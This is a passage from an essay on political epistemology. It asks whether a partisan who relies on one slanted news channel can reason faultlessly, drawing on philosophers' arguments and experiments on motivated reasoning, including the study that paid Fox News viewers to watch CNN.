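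Woodard also cites experiments in which party labels led people away from their own values. Howard Lavine and colleagues asked partisans to choose between two policies. Without labels, people tended to choose the policy closer to their stated values. When labels showed that their party supported the other policy, many switched, and the probability of choosing the closer policy fell by more than 0.3. This happened only among people who were firmly attached to their party. Such cues can also mislead people who know a lot about politics, according to studies of mock or real voting choices. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk found that when the opposing candidate held views unusual for their party, the probability that well-informed voters chose the candidate they would have preferred with full information fell from 0.77 to 0.58.

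In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi explains how loyalty could shape people's beliefs without their noticing. He thinks this is likely when three conditions hold: being wrong does the believer almost no harm, other people care what she believes, and the evidence is too complicated to check easily. Political beliefs often meet all three. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a false opinion about rent caps has almost no effect on the voter, but an unpopular one might lose her friends. She may then settle on the popular opinion without realizing it and find arguments for it, and when she introspects, she will think the arguments persuaded her.

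According to Joshi, beliefs that people form in this way were never justified. This doesn't apply to Dana, because her beliefs come from the reports. If all her neighbours switched parties but the reports stayed the same, her opinion of rent caps wouldn't change.

But Joshi also advises people to become less confident whenever the three conditions hold, and they may well hold for Dana. He compares this to flying at high altitude, where lack of oxygen can damage a pilot's judgment without his feeling any different. A sensible pilot trusts his judgment less there, even if he is in fact getting enough oxygen. If Dana learned about the psychology behind Joshi's argument, she should probably become a little less confident too, even though her reasoning has been fine. So his criticism applies mainly to people unlike her, but his argument could also give her new evidence that she would have to take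 into account.

### When one party seems right about everything

Woodard takes from Joshi an argument that bears more directly on whether Dana reasons well. Whether abortion is wrong has almost nothing to do with whether guns should be easier to buy. If you side with one party on a long list of unrelated questions like these, you have to suppose that the other party's supporters are wrong about nearly all of them, which is much worse than they would do by tossing coins. Woodard sees no plausible explanation for such a poor record. She thinks it more likely that something irrelevant has influenced your beliefs or that you have seen only a biased selection of the evidence.

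Dana's opinions on rents, policing, wind farms and school funding follow this pattern. Suppose she has heard reports on ten unrelated questions, and they favour the same party on at least nine. If fair reports were equally likely to favour either party on each question, they would favour this party on nine or more only about 1% of the time. Reports from a channel slanted toward the party would do so almost always. If Dana initially thought such a slant 1% likely, she should now think it about 48% likely.

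But she may have thought from the beginning that one party could be right more often. Suppose she gave each party a 10% chance of being so much better that fair reports would favour it nine times in ten. If one party is that much better, fair reports on ten questions would favour it on at least nine of them about 74% of the time. Because this could also explain lopsided reports, her suspicion of a slant should rise from 1% to only about 11%.

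Whether Dana can be faultless therefore depends partly on whether it was reasonable to take that possibility seriously. It may have been, because a party that listened more carefully to researchers could be right about many otherwise unrelated questions. Dana could also suppose that the other party's supporters are wrong because their channel is slanted, which would explain the dismal record that puzzles Woodard. But the more common she thinks slanted channels are, the more likely hers is to be one.

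### Whether to watch the other side's news

Worsnip's main conclusion is that people ought to get their news from across the political spectrum. Journalists of every political persuasion are tempted to play down facts that are inconvenient for their views, and readers can't correct for stories they have never heard of. He suggests that British readers compare the daily emails from the left-leaning *Guardian* and the right-leaning *Times* for two weeks. He predicts they will find no outright falsehoods in either, but that each will play down some news that the other reports. People short of time can read less of one and more of the other.

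On this view, Dana's main fault is her choice of sources. Worsnip allows people to skip a source if they are justified in thinking its facts are unreliable, but Dana has no such justification for never having tried another channel.

Worsnip's second criticism is about belief. Studies of human reasoning suggest that everyone, including journalists, is prone to such influences, which is evidence that any particular channel may be affected, even one that seems fair. He says that nobody can be justified in feeling confident that her favourite source is free of them until she has compared it with others.

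If Dana knows this about journalists, a 1% suspicion of her channel was too low. If the right starting point was 10%, the pattern of nine questions out of ten would raise her suspicion to about 57%, even if she took seriously the possibility that one party is much better than the other. She could hardly be faultless if she then kept treating the channel's reports as a fair sample. To stay faultless, she must either know very little about how journalists work or have some reason to think her channel is an exception. Many adults know enough to be wary, so this is probably the strictest limit on who could be in her position.

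Westfall would object to a general duty to diversify. If the sources outside your circle are bad, he says, giving them more credit will leave you in "an epistemic junkyard". He thinks people should trust sources as far as their evidence supports, even if a more open policy would sometimes bring them closer to the truth. Worsnip's point about journalists is itself part of the evidence, so the two views are closer than they seem. Westfall's student has good reason to think her professors know more than the people on the forums, but Dana has no comparable reason to think her editors choose stories more fairly than their rivals do.

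Woodard also suggests that people without the time to follow several sources could hold fewer or weaker political opinions. They could study one or two issues they care about and suspend judgment on many others. Someone who has adopted her party's view that the minimum wage should be 15 dollars could settle on 12 instead. This seems sensible advice for Paul, because he is more confident than his evidence justifies. Dana could rationally follow it only to the extent that she has reason to doubt her channel.

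### Telling motive from trust

It is hard to tell whether real partisans are more like Paul or Dana. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people reason toward a conclusion they want for a purpose other than accuracy, such as fitting in. In a 2013 experiment that Millar describes, James Druckman and colleagues gave people a strong argument on one side of a policy question and a weak argument on the other. People who saw only the arguments moved toward the side with the strong one. But when people learned that their party's members of Congress supported the side with the weak argument, they moved toward that side instead.

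This could come from loyalty rather than reason, but someone who wanted only to be right might do the same if she thought her party's politicians knew more about the policy than she did. Millar says that most experiments on partisan belief are open to both interpretations, and cites a 2019 article by Druckman and Mary McGrath that discusses the problem in detail. People who seem to be protecting their side may instead disagree with others about which sources are credible.

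Robin Bayes and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in a 2020 experiment with Republicans. They gave some participants material designed to make them worry about the unity of their group. Some participants then read that most Republicans accept that the climate is changing. If people believe things in order to fit in, this message should have been more persuasive to those who had received the unity material than to those who hadn't, but the study found no significant difference. Millar adds that a positive result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because material about Republican unity also makes people think about what other Republicans believe, and they might treat that as evidence.

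Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a neater way to tell the explanations apart. Suppose an experimenter asks you to estimate a crime figure, and you give the median of your beliefs, the number you think is as likely to be too high as too low. A source then tells you the true figure is higher. You know that the source either always tells the truth or always lies, but not which.

You estimate a 50% chance that the true figure is higher, so a truthful source had a 50% chance of saying "higher". A lying source says "higher" when the true figure is lower, which also had a 50% chance. The message was equally likely from either source, so by Bayes' rule it is no evidence about which one you have. This is true however strong your political opinions are, because your estimate already takes them into account. If people still trust the source more when its message suits their politics,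 their prior beliefs can't explain why.

Thaler found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on all seven topics he lists, which include immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. This is some of the best evidence that many partisans are unlike Dana, who would trust the source equally whichever side its message favored.

The method depends on people giving their true medians. If you actually thought it 60% likely that the crime figure was above your estimate, you would have good reason to put slightly more trust in a source that said "higher." People whose estimates were off in this way could look motivated when they weren't, if their errors were related to their politics. Thaler's result also concerns people in general, so some individuals may show no such tendency. It also doesn't measure how much of partisans' everyday beliefs comes from motivated reasoning rather than from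 differences in trust built up over many years.

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the topic. In *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), people with greater cognitive ability were better at judging news, including news that contradicted their own positions. But on some topics, they showed more motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning was also greater on complex topics than on simple ones, which fits Joshi's claim that it is common where evidence is hard to check. People who trusted institutions more showed less of it. Trustworthy institutions may discourage motivated reasoning, or people who reason in this way may come to distrust institutions.

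Even if motivated reasoning were rare, that wouldn't show that most partisans are rational, because people can also be irrational about whom they trust. Woodard cites a 2019 experiment by Joseph Marks and colleagues, who asked people to sort invented shapes called "blaps". Participants could see how well others had done at the task, yet they preferred to consult people who shared their politics over people who were more accurate. They gave too little weight to track records, whereas Dana relies on one. But *Partisan Motivated Reasoning and Misinformation in the Media* reports an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans saw a true or false news excerpt with a CNN label, a Fox News label or no label. Neither group judged the excerpts blindly by their source.

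### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

A test of whether people believe false stories would not identify viewers like Dana. Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, ran 11 monthly surveys with 15,000 participants in the United States. When people had to choose between a true political story and a fake one, 47% confidently chose the true story, only 3% confidently chose the fake one, and the rest were unsure. Dana's problem is that there are true stories she hasn't heard, and she might still do very well on this test because everything she has heard is true.

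David Broockman and Joshua Kalla came closer to testing for this in September 2020, when they paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch its rival CNN. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR 2022), they recruited roughly 800 people who watched Fox News for about 14 hours a week and hardly ever watched CNN, and 92% of them called themselves Republicans. Broockman and Kalla assigned more than 300 of them to watch CNN for $15 an hour and quizzed them regularly to make sure they did. These viewers averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week. The others served as a comparison group.

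Many of the viewers who switched changed their minds about COVID-19 and postal voting, according to TheWrap's *Researchers Paid Fox News Viewers to Watch CNN*. Broockman and Kalla summed up the result in the title of their final version, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). They also found what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot explains this in *Priority Theme Spotlight* as networks choosing what to report according to whether it helps their side. Dana's channel is slanted in the same way.

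The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans believe things only to fit in. The viewers presumably had the same friends and the same party throughout the month, so the social rewards for their opinions hardly changed. But their beliefs changed with the news they heard, as Dana's would.

This doesn't show that their earlier beliefs were rational. Someone who had believed whatever flattered his party might also change his mind if he heard unflattering facts for six hours a week. These viewers also had to be paid to watch CNN, and PolitiFact quotes Broockman as saying that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences don't want to watch anything else. Westfall could defend the viewers if they avoided CNN because they had good reason to think it unreliable. But if they avoided it because they didn't want to hear what it would report, their choice of sources was at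 fault, even if they reasoned well from what they heard.

The experiment is a limited test of whether changing sources corrects people's beliefs. As the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction reports, Broockman and Kalla didn't tell the paid viewers to stop watching Fox News, and some recorded it to watch later. The study covered only television, so it may have missed changes in what people read online. CNN also has its own view of what is newsworthy, so a person whose beliefs move closer to its coverage doesn't necessarily get closer to the truth on every question. The safest conclusion is that people can learn things from the other side's news that their own side leaves out, as Worsnip would expect.

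### Looking for people like Dana

Unlike Dana, the Fox News viewers knew that CNN existed, and most of them must have heard people call Fox News slanted. Dana's position is probably more common among teenagers who have heard only their parents' news, or in places where one outlet supplies nearly all the news and nobody dares to criticise it.

Still, people may be in Dana's position to different degrees. A viewer might have evidence that her channel's political coverage is slightly slanted, and discount it accordingly, when the slant is actually much larger. Her remaining confidence would be rational, but her opinions would still lean toward one party. There may be many such people, including some who follow several outlets. They would serve Kelly's purposes nearly as well as Dana does.

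None of these experiments could show that someone like Dana cannot exist. Even if every partisan who took part in them reasoned badly, someone else could still reason well from the same broadcasts, just as someone can add up a long column of figures correctly when everyone else in the room has got it wrong. To find out how many people do reason well, researchers would have to know what each viewer had heard about her sources as well as what she had heard from them. They could then work out how confident she should be, and check whether she would be equally confident if the same evidence favoured the other party.
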